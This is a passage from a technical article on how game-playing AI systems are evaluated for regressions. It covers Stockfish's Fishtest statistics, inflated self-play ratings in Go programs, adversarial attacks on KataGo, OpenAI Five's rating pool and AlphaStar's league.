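| 0 and 5 / 0 and 5 (older) | 5% | 5% | 0.25% | 33 |
| −1 and 3 / 0 and 2 (January 2020) | 19% | 5% | 0.93% | 121 |
| −0.5 and 1.5 / 0.25 and 1.75 (later) | 19% | 1.9% | 0.36% | 47 |
| 0 and 2 / 0.5 and 2.5 (2026) | 5% | 1.2% | 0.06% | 8 |

The January 2020 settings let through almost four times as many useless patches as the older ones, but they were better at accepting small improvements. A patch with a real gain of 2 points would usually fail the older test, which compared a gain of 0 points against a gain of 5. With 13,000 candidates, even the strictest settings produce a few false passes, whereas a single test with a 5% error rate would produce 650.

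Repeated attempts raise the risk that a useless change passes. If a developer submits five variants of a useless idea, the chance that at least one passes both stages is 4.6% under the January 2020 settings and 0.3% under the 2026 settings. The Fishtest FAQ limits developers to four or five tries per idea. Developers may also test two patches that narrowly failed together, but no more than two, and only if both are trivial.

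Michel Van den Bergh, who helped develop Fishtest's statistics, replied to lucasart that most submitted patches are at best neutral. In an earlier measurement, their effects formed a bell curve centred on −1 Elo point, with a standard deviation of 1. If those effects were the same at both speeds, the January 2020 settings would pass about 250 of 13,000 patches, and only about nine of the 250 would be harmful. Five harmful patches in quick succession would then be surprising if each had been tested only once. Repeated attempts may partly explain them, and so may bad luck in the regression test that prompted the concern.

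Non-regression tests let small losses accumulate more easily. A simplification that weakens the engine by half a normalised Elo point, or about a quarter of an ordinary Elo point, passes both stages about 46% of the time. Twenty such simplifications would lower the engine's rating by about 5 ordinary Elo points. None of the twenty tests would measure that total, because each compares the new version only with its predecessor, which already includes the earlier losses.

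### Matches against a past release

A match against an older, fixed version can reveal such a slow decline. According to an answer in the Lichess forum thread *Quick question*, patches are tested against the latest development version, usually in two SPRT tests, while periodic progression tests use the last full release as the opponent over a fixed number of games. The FAQ calls these matches regression tests but says they are meant to measure progress, since harmful patches very rarely get past the ordinary tests. Even so, one of these matches detected a problem in January 2020.

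The total gain in these matches is usually smaller than the sum of the gains measured for the individual patches. According to the FAQ, this is partly because lucky patches are more likely to pass, so the estimates for passing patches are too high on average. They would be unbiased only if failed patches were counted too. In the project's own tests, Stockfish 15 was 36 points stronger than Stockfish 14. Spread over 200 retained changes, that is 0.18 points each, far less than the margin of error in any one test.

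The opening book also affects selection, because patches that happen to suit Fishtest's openings are more likely to pass. These patches may lose part of their gain when the book changes. The FAQ warns developers not to compare two books by playing the current version against an old one, because the current version has an advantage in the book used to select its patches. Playing more games from the same openings would not remove this bias, but a book that wasn't used to choose the patches, like a held-out opponent, would give a fairer estimate.

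Next Chess Move, a site independent of the project, aims to play 20,000 games between each development version and the same old release. In one batch of 488 games (Next Chess Move, 2025), a September 2025 version won 196 and lost 42 against Stockfish 15, a lead of 114 Elo points, with a margin of error of 13. At 20,000 games, the margin shrinks to about 2 points. That is too wide to detect a single quarter-point loss, but a steady decline would show up over many versions.

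### Passing the wrong test

Good statistics don't help if the developers merge different code from what they tested. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026) records that the maintainers reverted a patch for this reason in May 2026. The patch's description linked to two test results from different versions of the code. The merged version had passed the long non-regression test but failed the short one. It was also a substantive change, so it should have undergone the stricter gain tests.

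Developers provide a signature with each Fishtest submission, which is the number of positions the new version searches in a standard benchmark. Comparing the signatures of both tested versions with that of the merged code might have caught the mismatch.

The developers sometimes knowingly accept a regression. Another change from May 2026, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026), adjusted the engine's settings for very long games. It passed two gain tests in such games, with leads of about 1.4 and 2.4 points. A separate match in short games showed a loss of 1.5 points, with a margin of 1.5, so the new version was probably weaker than its predecessor at that speed.

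### Gains against other engines

Fishtest measures only progress against earlier versions of Stockfish. In the robot chases, this kind of progress did not always carry over to other opponents. Rating lists that include rival engines offer a way to check whether it does for Stockfish.

In January 2026, Pohl had Stockfish 17.1 and a newer development version each play 1,000 games against each of the same 14 rival engines, plus 1,000 games against each other. The newer version rated 22 points higher, with a margin of 4 on each rating. Three weeks later the project released Stockfish 18, and its own figures imply a similar gain. Stockfish 17.1 was up to 20 points ahead of version 17, and Stockfish 18 was up to 46 points ahead of it, a difference of about 26. According to a reply to Pohl (2020), in *SPCC*, Pohl's list and Fishtest's then-latest regression test had also shown the same gain for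 a May 2020 version over Stockfish 11.

The size of a gain depends on how the tester plays and counts the games. When Pohl rescored the January tournament by pairs, so that winning a pair counted as one win, the same 22-point lead became 68 points. Longer thinking time had the opposite effect. In November 2026, Pohl (2026), in *VLTC Stockfish testing*, published matches of 3,000 games between each past release and Stockfish 19, with 30 minutes per player. The gains were smaller than in the release notes for Stockfish 17, for version 18 and for Stockfish 19:

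| Step | Gain in the project's tests | Gain in Pohl's long games |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 to 17 | up to 46 | 35 |
| Stockfish 17 to 18 | up to 46 | 29 |
| Stockfish 18 to 19 | up to 44 | 30 |

Each newer release scored higher against Stockfish 19 than the one before it, from 36.9% for version 16 to 45.8% for version 18. The older releases did not play each other in these matches, so the results do not rule out a cycle among them.

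Stockfish's results are less impressive in Fischer Random, a chess variant in which the back-rank pieces start in shuffled positions. The volunteers behind the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) rated Stockfish 17.1 at 4,081 points in December 2025 (CCRL, 2025) and Stockfish 18 at 4,103 in February 2026 (CCRL, 2026), each with a margin of 10 to 12 points. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* shows Stockfish 18 down to 4,093, behind a rival called Reckless at 4,101 (Banks, 2026). The margins overlap, so it is unclear from the list which engine is stronger.

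Overall, Stockfish's gains against its own past versions have carried over to other engines much better than the evolved robots' gains carried over to other opponents. One possible reason is that calculating further and judging positions more accurately helps against almost any chess opponent, whereas waiting for prey to come close works only against prey that keeps moving. Stockfish also learns from a separate engine. The training data for its evaluation network include more than 100 billion positions scored by Leela Chess Zero.

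## Go programs: promotion matches and a weakness they missed

Unlike Stockfish, a program that learns by self-play produces new versions on its own, sometimes hundreds in a few days, so its developers need an automatic rule for choosing which to use. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) used a promotion match.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo Zero learned the game entirely from self-play, starting with random moves. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search used both to look ahead.

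### The 55% rule

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) describe the match in *ELF OpenGo*, their account of rebuilding DeepMind's method. After every 1,000 training steps, a copy of the network played 400 games against the reigning version. If the copy won at least 55% of them, it became the reigning version. The reigning version generated the self-play games that the network learned from, so the match also kept a temporarily weakened network from producing the training data.

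A network as strong as the reigning one wins 200 of the 400 games on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10 games. To pass, it needs 220 wins, two standard deviations above that average, which happens about 2.6% of the time (2.0% if the rule requires more than 55%). The three-day training run produced about 700 candidates over 700,000 steps. If each had been only as strong as the reigning version, about 18 would still have passed.

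The rule also rejects most small improvements. A score of 55% corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points, and a candidate that is truly 20 points better passes only about 21% of the time. Stockfish's sequential test has to detect gains of around 2 points, for which 400 games would be far too few. The coarser rule worked for AlphaGo Zero because training produced another candidate 1,000 steps later.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly, without the "oscillations or catastrophic forgetting" that earlier research had suggested. A smooth rating curve is weak evidence that these problems were absent, because one number per version can hide a cycle. Direct matches are more informative. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, was rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, an earlier program that had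 also learned from human games. Under the Elo formula, that lead gives an expected score of 87%. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games, although the players had more thinking time in this match than in the games used to calculate the ratings.

### Training without the match

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, had no promotion match. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain that it kept a single network, updated it continually and always used the latest parameters for self-play. It did not wait for one round of training and testing to finish before starting the next. AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

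Tian and colleagues compared the two procedures by training a small network with each for 12 hours. The network trained without promotion matches beat the other 100–0. They had expected a large difference because the AlphaZero procedure wastes less time waiting. The result is therefore little evidence of whether promotion matches pick the right networks. It also comes from one pair of short runs, in which speed matters most.

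Without a promotion match, the latest network can be worse than an earlier one. ELF OpenGo largely followed AlphaZero's procedure, and its strength fluctuated considerably throughout training, even against weaker, fixed opponents. After training, the developers therefore compared saved versions in pairs, which in effect served as a promotion match, and released one from step 1.29 million of 1.5 million.

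The ELF OpenGo developers also tested the program's handling of ladders separately. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it, often across the whole board. Human beginners learn early to check whether a ladder will work. On a set of 100 ladder positions, the program's mistakes became rarer while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) stayed fixed. They became more common after the developers lowered the rate, then rarer again. The increase was a regression in a basic skill, and it would have been hard to find from the win rate alone.

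### Why self-play ratings inflate

Developers who test each network only against its predecessor often add up the gains to get a rating for the whole lineage. Tian and colleagues call such a rating "inflated", for two reasons. It rises whenever a network beats the one just before it, however badly it does against older ones. It also tends to rise faster when the developers compare more closely spaced versions. Suppose the second network beats the first 60% of the time and the third beats the second 60% of the time, but the third beats the first only 65% of the time. Adding the two steps gives a gain of 141 points, while comparing the third network directly with the first gives 108.

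In ELF OpenGo's training, chained ratings based on every 25,000th step climbed higher than those based on every 50,000th step of the same run. Both rose almost steadily. The researchers then played a full tournament among the versions and rated them by Nash averaging, a method from Balduzzi and colleagues that scores each version against a weighted mix of the pool. The weights are chosen so that no version in the pool can beat the mix on average. By this measure, the network got worse between steps 300,000 and 400,000, a decline that did not show up in the chained ratings.

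Leela Zero, a volunteer project that reproduced AlphaGo Zero, kept promotion matches with a threshold of about 55%. Its results show how much a chain of such matches can inflate the measured gain. A contributor to the forum thread *LZ's progression* (2018) listed 11 successive promotions from April and May 2018, in which the winners scored between 54% and 59% in matches of roughly 430 games. Multiplying the odds, as the Elo formula does, predicts that the newest network would beat the oldest in 93% of games. When the contributor played the two against each other, the newest won 78 of 100. The gain was about 456 Elo points when calculated from the chain, but only about 220 when calculated from the direct match. The direct match had a standard error of only 4 percentage points, so chance in that match does not explain the gap.

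Lucky candidates can account for nearly all of the difference between the chained and direct results. The direct result implies a true gain of 20 points per promotion, while the chained gain was 41. Most candidates that are 20 points better than the reigning network fail a 400-game match, and those that pass score about 56.3% on average, which looks like a gain of 44 points. A cycle among the networks could have contributed, but it isn't needed to explain the difference. Another forum member gave the extreme example of a faulty program that plays at random with every network. A few candidates would still pass by luck, so the rating would keep rising indefinitely.

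A program's gains against its own earlier versions can also fail to carry over to other programs. In the same thread, a contributor reported that ELF OpenGo won 93% of its games against one Leela Zero network. Four promotions later, Leela Zero's chained rating was about 150 points higher, which should have cut ELF OpenGo's score to about 85%, but ELF OpenGo won 94%. The contributor suggested three possible explanations: chance, a simultaneous change in Leela Zero's settings, or a growing similarity in the two programs' styles, which would leave the weaker one fewer ways to win. The thread doesn't include the number of games in these matches, so the results suggest a possible problem but don't reliably measure it.

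Chained ratings can be wrong even when no promotion rule favours lucky candidates. In the forum thread *best way to determine elos of a group*, Shawul described training a chess network without promotion matches and playing 200 games between each version and the next. The chained ratings placed a network with 40,000 training games below the random player it had started from, but in a direct match it was at least 100 points stronger. Another forum member, Michel, explained that such a chain is right on average if the developer keeps every version, but that its error grows with every link.

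Michel's remedy was to anchor the chain with occasional matches against a fixed opponent. Comparing two neighbouring versions only through that opponent would take about four times as many games as a direct match. Even with an anchor, ratings still depend on which other programs are in the pool. For this reason, *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fixes one program's rating at 1,000 but presents the other ratings only as supplementary information. For small board games, *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (2020) likewise found that ratings computed during self-play differed greatly from those in a tournament with several opponents.

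KataGo, another open-source Go program, faced a broader range of opponents. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), its creator, David Wu, matched it against ELF OpenGo and roughly every fifth Leela Zero network from the 30th to the 225th. These frozen versions came from other projects, so KataGo could not have gained points against them just by learning to beat its own predecessor.

### An attacker trained against a frozen KataGo

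By 2022, KataGo was far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, which researchers call an adversarial policy. Unlike in self-play, the program always trained against a frozen KataGo network and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not see the network's parameters.

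The attacker, built by a different team from KataGo's, started from random parameters, partly so that it would look for weaknesses instead of becoming another good Go player. At first it would have lost nearly every game against the latest KataGo and learned little. The researchers therefore used earlier KataGo checkpoints as practice opponents, starting with an early one and switching to a later one whenever the attacker was winning often enough. After it reached the latest network, they gradually increased the number of positions KataGo searched per move.

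A Go game ends when both players pass. The first attacker got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules that KataGo used, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the patched version, and the second attacker exposed a more serious weakness. The attacker builds a small group that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Even someone who has played for a few months might see the danger and save the ring.

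This attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, more than enough for superhuman play, it still lost 95.7% of games. Without the patch it lost 97.3%, so the patch did not cause the weakness. At 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

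The weakness was not limited to KataGo. With no further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat such programs, and the attacker was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of theirs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, won far more often. After studying the attacker's games, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. Other players have since used the method against several more Go programs.

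### What matches between versions could not reveal

KataGo had trained by playing itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one high-end graphics processor. This had not removed the weakness, and further matches between its checkpoints would have been unlikely to expose it. A program loses to the ring attack only if its opponent builds the ring and recognizes that it can be captured. Wu suggested that KataGo-like programs struggle to judge ring-shaped groups, which are normally very rare. If both players misjudge them, one leaves the ring undefended and the other does not attack it, so their results against each other do not reveal the mistake. A match against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would probably have missed the weakness too, because those programs shared it despite coming from separate training runs.

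Thirty checkpoints can share a broad weakness but differ in exactly which moves exploit it. Wang and colleagues trained one attacker against the latest network and another against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training. Each did better against the network it had trained against, even though the latest was the stronger player. Similarly, as the attacker that used the passing trick adapted to the latest network, its win rate against the older checkpoint fell from over 90% to about 22%.

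An even earlier checkpoint resisted the later attacks better. A tester who used the attacker as a fixed opponent might have reported a regression between that checkpoint and its successors, but the attacker had trained mostly against the later networks, which could also explain the difference. The team's Go expert also studied games from partway through the attacker's training, before it had settled on rings. The early checkpoint did not seem to anticipate the trap. It made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some happened to save the threatened group.

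### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022, at first starting 0.08% of self-play games from them. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network searching just 32 positions per move. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move. Its win rate against the old KataGo network fell from 97% to 56%.

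Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retested this defence after much more training and tested two others. The second defence was a nine-round arms race in which the researchers first trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the attacker and the rest against itself. The third defence replaced the convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

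All three fell to newly trained attackers:

| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's wins | Positions searched per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, from the arms race's last attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
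| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, from a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | ring with small groups inside | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did help. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4% of games once KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and attacks on defended programs generally needed more computation. But the attacks often needed far less computation than had gone into training the defended program. That attacker used under 5% as much, and the two-stone trick used about 6%.

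The arms race is a particularly clear test of what a pool of past opponents can show. Given enough search, the final KataGo beat all eight earlier attackers, losing only a small percentage of games. Tseng and colleagues compared every KataGo version with every attacker, and the results came close to the ideal of a master tournament, with newer versions on each side usually beating older opponents. Although this record suggested that KataGo had become robust, a new attacker that had never met the intermediate versions found another form of the same ring attack. The rings hardly vary in difficulty for a human, but the network had not learned a defence that covered them all.

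Wu had proposed that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by a local method that breaks down on large groups. The transformer result makes this explanation less likely. The transformer learned only from its own games and, though weaker than KataGo, reached roughly top-human level with a lot of search. It still lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never played against it. The researchers suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program is unlikely to explore unfamiliar positions against an opponent that chooses moves the same way. They have not shown this directly, and a much larger transformer might do better.

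### Whether an attacker measures strength

These attackers are poor Go players. A novice on the team beat both of the original attackers, and the ring attacker earned a novice's rank after playing over 2,300 games on a public server. One could reply that losing to such a player is not evidence about KataGo's strength.

The reply is correct if strength means the average result against a broad range of opponents. A program that wins 90% of its games against 99 opponents and 3% against an attacker still averages 89%. KataGo remained stronger than any human in normal play, and a developer would learn little about the general strength of two networks by testing them against the attacker. Wang and colleagues were looking for a specific weakness, so they wanted an attacker that beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo beats. A program that simply played better Go would not have revealed such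 a weakness.

The attacker measures exploitability, which is how much an opponent can gain by playing specifically against one program. No one can compute this exactly for Go, but each successful attack gives a lower bound. Exploitability matters whenever opponents can choose their strategy after studying the program. The human results are good evidence that it matters outside the laboratory, because Pelrine needed neither KataGo's network nor a large computer during play. The passing trick is weaker evidence, since it depended on a scoring convention and a simple rule stopped it.

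Developers can add old attackers to the opponent pool. As with any frozen opponent, a new loss to one of them indicates a regression, whatever the attacker's rank, but a win may mean only that the network has learned to handle that attacker's version of the trick. Testing for the weakness itself requires training a new attacker against the new network, which takes far more computation than playing games against a saved one. In the nine-round arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

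## OpenAI Five: a rating from 83 frozen agents

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players each try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. Every player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI's program for the game, OpenAI Five, learned by self-play between June 2018 and April 2019, with copies of one neural network controlling all five heroes. Near the end of that training, it beat OG, the reigning world champions. Matches against professionals were too rare to guide daily work, so the developers built an automatic test from earlier versions of the program.

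### A new rating every two hours

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a pool of 83 frozen reference agents. Most came from OpenAI Five's training history, and some weaker ones came from smaller experiments. The developers rated these agents by playing them against each other many times, and set the scale so that random play scored 0. A hand-written program that could beat beginners but not amateurs scored about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG scored 254.

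During training, a separate group of computers downloaded the newest version, played 750 games between it and the reference agents, and recorded its rating. They then repeated this with whichever version was newest, which gave the developers a new rating about every two hours.

The ratings used TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft built for matching players on its Xbox gaming service. An Elo rating is a single number. TrueSkill stores two for each player, an estimate of skill μ and the uncertainty of that estimate σ. The chance that X beats Y, ignoring draws, is

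P(X beats Y) = Φ( (μ_X − μ_Y) / √(2β² + σ_X² + σ_Y²) )

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z, and β is how much a player's performance varies from game to game. After each game the system moves μ towards the result, with larger steps when σ is large. Suppose a new agent beats a reference agent that has the same μ and no uncertainty. With OpenAI's settings, the win adds 5.4 points if the new agent's σ is 8.3, its starting value, but only 0.13 points once σ has fallen to 1. A basic Elo update would be the same size in both cases. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel found in *TrueSkill* that the system predicted winners only slightly better than Elo in one-on-one games of Halo 2, with error rates of 32.4% and 33.2%. TrueSkill's ratings settled much faster, though, which matters when a new version appears every few minutes.

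OpenAI's only change to the usual rating method was to update just the new agent's rating after a game, instead of both players' ratings. If the reference ratings had moved too, every improved version would have lowered them, and a rating of 200 in March would not have meant the same as a rating of 200 in October. Fixed references also avoid the inflation seen in Leela Zero's chained ratings. However, any error in a reference agent's rating stays there and shifts the rating of every new version that plays it.

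Berner and colleagues report that a gap of about 8.3 points corresponds to an 80% win rate, so random play and the version that beat the champions are about thirty such gaps apart. The formula gives 92% for the same gap if both ratings are exact. It gives 79% if one player's σ is still at its starting value, which may explain the published 80%.

### What the nearby opponents could not show

The evaluation computers avoided reference agents rated more than 10 points above or below the new version. With larger gaps, Berner and colleagues expected win rates above 85% or below 15%. Avoiding these games is sensible for measuring strength, because under TrueSkill's bell-curve model, a game that one side should win 99% of the time gives about a ninth as much information about the difference in skill as an even game.

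The method could detect a general decline. In a later training run, agents began to use Divine Rapier, an item that enemies can pick up when its owner dies, and their rating against the reference agents fell. When the developers repeated the experiment without the item, the rating kept rising.

Because the evaluation uses only similarly rated opponents, it can easily miss a narrower regression. Suppose a version rated 250 can no longer handle the style of an agent rated 190 and now loses to it more often than it wins. The evaluation never pairs the two, so the rating does not change. Version D regressed against A in the same way in the four-version example.

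Checking for it would have taken only about 20 games against each of the 83 agents. That is 1,660 games, or about four and a half hours at the pace of the ordinary evaluation. If a version should beat an old opponent 99% of the time, it would lose three or more of 20 games by chance in only about one in a thousand such sets. A developer could run this check once a week and leave the two-hourly rating as it is.

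### Past selves as training opponents

OpenAI Five also played against its past versions during training, through a separate system. It played 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against earlier ones, so that it wouldn't forget how to beat opponents other than its immediate predecessor. Every ten iterations (of 32 parameter updates each), the system added the current version to the training pool. A run of more than 220,000 iterations therefore added some 22,000 versions, most of them nearly identical to the ones just before and after.

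Each past version i had a quality score q_i, and the system chose it with a probability p_i proportional to e^(q_i). A new entry started with the highest score in the pool. If the past version won, its score stayed the same. If the learner won, the score fell:

q_i ← q_i − η / (N × p_i)

N is the number of past versions, and η is a constant that OpenAI set to 0.01. For example, three past versions with scores of 0, 1 and 2, from oldest to newest, have probabilities of 9.0%, 24.5% and 66.5%. If the learner beats the oldest, that version's score falls by 0.01 / (3 × 0.090) = 0.037, and its probability drops to 8.7%. A win over the newest would lower that version's score by only 0.005.

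Dividing by p_i corrects for how often the system picks each version. A version that is one-seventh as likely to be picked as another loses about seven times as much per defeat, so the two effects cancel. For each game the learner plays against the pool, a version's score falls on average by η/N times the learner's win rate against that version. Scores therefore fall fastest for versions that the learner always beats, regardless of how often the system picks them.

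However, a score can never rise. If the learner starts losing every game to the oldest of the three versions while winning half its games against the newest, the oldest becomes a frequent opponent again only because the other scores fall. Closing the gap of 2 points takes about 1,200 games against the pool. With 1,000 past versions, it would take about 400,000. Training would eventually correct a forgotten skill, but the scores would be slow to reveal it.

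Simpler schemes choose opponents by age. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a family of these schemes by a number δ between 0 and 1. The opponent is drawn uniformly from the most recent fraction 1 − δ of the learner's history, so δ = 0 allows any past version and δ = 1 allows only the latest. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues tried several values of δ on simulated bodies that wrestle and race. Training against only the latest version did worst. Drawing from the whole history worked best for a four-legged "ant", and drawing from the later half worked best for a humanoid.

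Over a whole run, uniform sampling picks older versions more often because they have been available for longer. If the pool grows by one version per game until it reaches 500, the learner will meet the first version about ten times as often as the 250th. Hernandez and colleagues designed a recency-weighted rule to correct this, but in repeated rock-paper-scissors their agent went back to cycling, which it had not done with uniform sampling. Ding saw a milder problem in simulated badminton, where progress tended to level off when training used only recent opponents. The second half of training therefore drew 70% of opponents from a broad range of older checkpoints, still with some preference for newer ones.

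Training against old opponents can also waste time. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), about a card game with hidden hands, compares training against the current self with training against past checkpoints. With one learning method, training against the current self produced win rates of 90.1%, 64.8% and 43.5% in three tests, while training against past checkpoints produced 88.7%, 61.6% and 40.6%. The paper's explanation is that old checkpoints make mistakes the learner can already exploit. The tests measured average strength, so they do not show whether the agent trained against its current self had forgotten anything. OpenAI's mixture is a compromise between the two approaches. *FootsiesGym* (2026) still uses the same 80/20 split for a fighting game, but favors past versions that often beat the learner.

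### Old agents in a new game

During the ten months, Dota 2's publisher, Valve, released new versions with new items, abilities and maps, and OpenAI kept adding parts of the game it had left out at first. Starting again after every change would have cost too much, so the developers altered the existing network, a process they called surgery. When they added a new input, for example, they set its connections to zero, so the network played exactly as before and could learn to use the input later.

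They had to perform the same surgery on the stored opponents, which otherwise could not run with the new code. If an operation failed to preserve behaviour exactly, every past version would play worse from then on, and the pool would become easier to beat without appearing to change.

Even a perfectly preserved agent was at a disadvantage in a version of the game it had not trained on. Berner and colleagues rated all versions of the agent in the final environment and warn that this biases their curve against the earlier ones. They think this bias contributes to a bend late in the curve, around the time of a major Dota 2 update. OpenAI (2019) reported that the version that beat OG won 99.9% of games against the August 2018 version, but noted that these games used the newest rules and that OpenAI had no other way to compare the two. Games under the old rules would have been biased toward the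 older version, and the true difference would probably lie between the two results.

The bias matters less when a tester is looking for regressions. If a new version loses to an old one that is playing an unfamiliar game, that is stronger evidence of a regression than a loss on equal terms. The tester should discount wins, which are easier against an opponent with that handicap.

### The second run

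After retiring OpenAI Five, the developers trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch. It used the final rules, code and network design throughout. After two months of training, with about a fifth as much computation, Rerun won over 98% of games against the final version of OpenAI Five.

This shows that the agent at the top of the pool was far from the best the method could produce. Its rating of 254 was the highest in one lineage, and another run soon exceeded it. Berner and colleagues conclude that the repeated surgery had left OpenAI Five stuck at a lower level. That is plausible, but Rerun also benefited from a cleaner training schedule based on ten months of lessons, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the surgery. Rerun had also trained only on the last major version of the game, while OpenAI Five had switched to it just 17 days before its training ended.

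Rerun did not train against OpenAI Five, which makes their match a better test than one between neighbouring checkpoints. But OpenAI Five is still only one opponent, and it used the same reward scheme and hand-written item-buying routines as Rerun, so a weakness that both shared would not show up in their games. The published list of major matches against people ends before Rerun's training began, so the 98% win rate is weak evidence of how much better Rerun would have done against humans.

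### Results against people

The matches against strong human teams broadly agree with the rising internal rating:

| Date | Opponents | OpenAI Five's results |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | commentators and former professionals | 2 wins, 1 loss |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 win, 2 losses |
| 22–23 August 2018 | two teams of top professionals | 2 losses |
| October 2018 to February 2019 | three professional teams | 10 wins |
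| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2 wins |

Conditions varied between the matches. In the game the program lost on 5 August, the audience had deliberately chosen bad heroes for it, and it estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before play began (OpenAI, 2018). Before the matches of 22–23 August, OpenAI removed a rule that gave each hero a private courier to deliver items. *The International 2018* (OpenAI, 2018) reports that the program had trained without the rule for only six days, but does not blame the change for the losses.

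A few days after beating OG, OpenAI Five played the public and won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Excluding the 3,140 games that people abandoned, it won 99.0%. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes one team responsible for ten of the 42 losses, all in a row. That streak is very unlikely to be luck against an opponent that loses one game in a hundred. The team's players avoided group fights, attacked along separate paths and used invisibility to escape, and the program was slow to defend its main building.

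The reference agents were unlikely to expose this weakness because OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group fights and most of the agents came from the same training history. Greg Brockman of OpenAI also called the program's hand-written parts a weakness that training would not fix, and past versions shared many of them. Four days of attempts by human players is a weaker test than training an attacker against a frozen copy, as researchers later did with KataGo.

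OpenAI had seen the same thing on a smaller scale. *More on Dota 2* (2017) shows the TrueSkill rating of a one-on-one predecessor, calculated from games between bots, climbing almost in a straight line. The bot beat several of the world's best players, but people then played over 1,000 games against it at a public event and found three kinds of exploit. In one, the player lured a crowd of computer-controlled soldiers into a chase around the map until the bot's tower fell.

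Rating a frozen version against people avoids some of these problems, but it is slow. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 1,069 games between one fixed checkpoint and human players of an online strategy game. The checkpoint should win half its games against a person rated 132 on the public ladder, with a margin of 120 to 151. OpenAI's evaluation computers took about three hours to play the same number of games.

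## AlphaStar: measuring forgetting in a league of past players

OpenAI rated each new version of its Dota 2 program against opponents of similar strength, so the program could forget how to beat a much older version without its rating changing. DeepMind's training system for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, instead estimated each learning agent's win rate against every past player. It used these estimates to choose opponents, so an agent more often faced past players it could no longer beat.

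StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight in real time. Each player commands one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, and can see enemy units only when they are near the player's own. Different kinds of army beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded human games and then improved by playing in a league. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked players on the game's official server.

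### Three kinds of agent

The league had 12 learning agents. The main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to use. Main exploiters searched for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters searched for strategies that no member of the league could beat. From time to time, the system froze a copy of each agent and added it to the league as a new "player".

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
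|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | current main agents and all past players | main agents, current or past | all past players |
| When the system adds a frozen copy | every 2 billion steps | after the exploiter beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | after the exploiter beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
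| Return to the imitation-trained starting point | never | after every copy | after a quarter of copies, at random |

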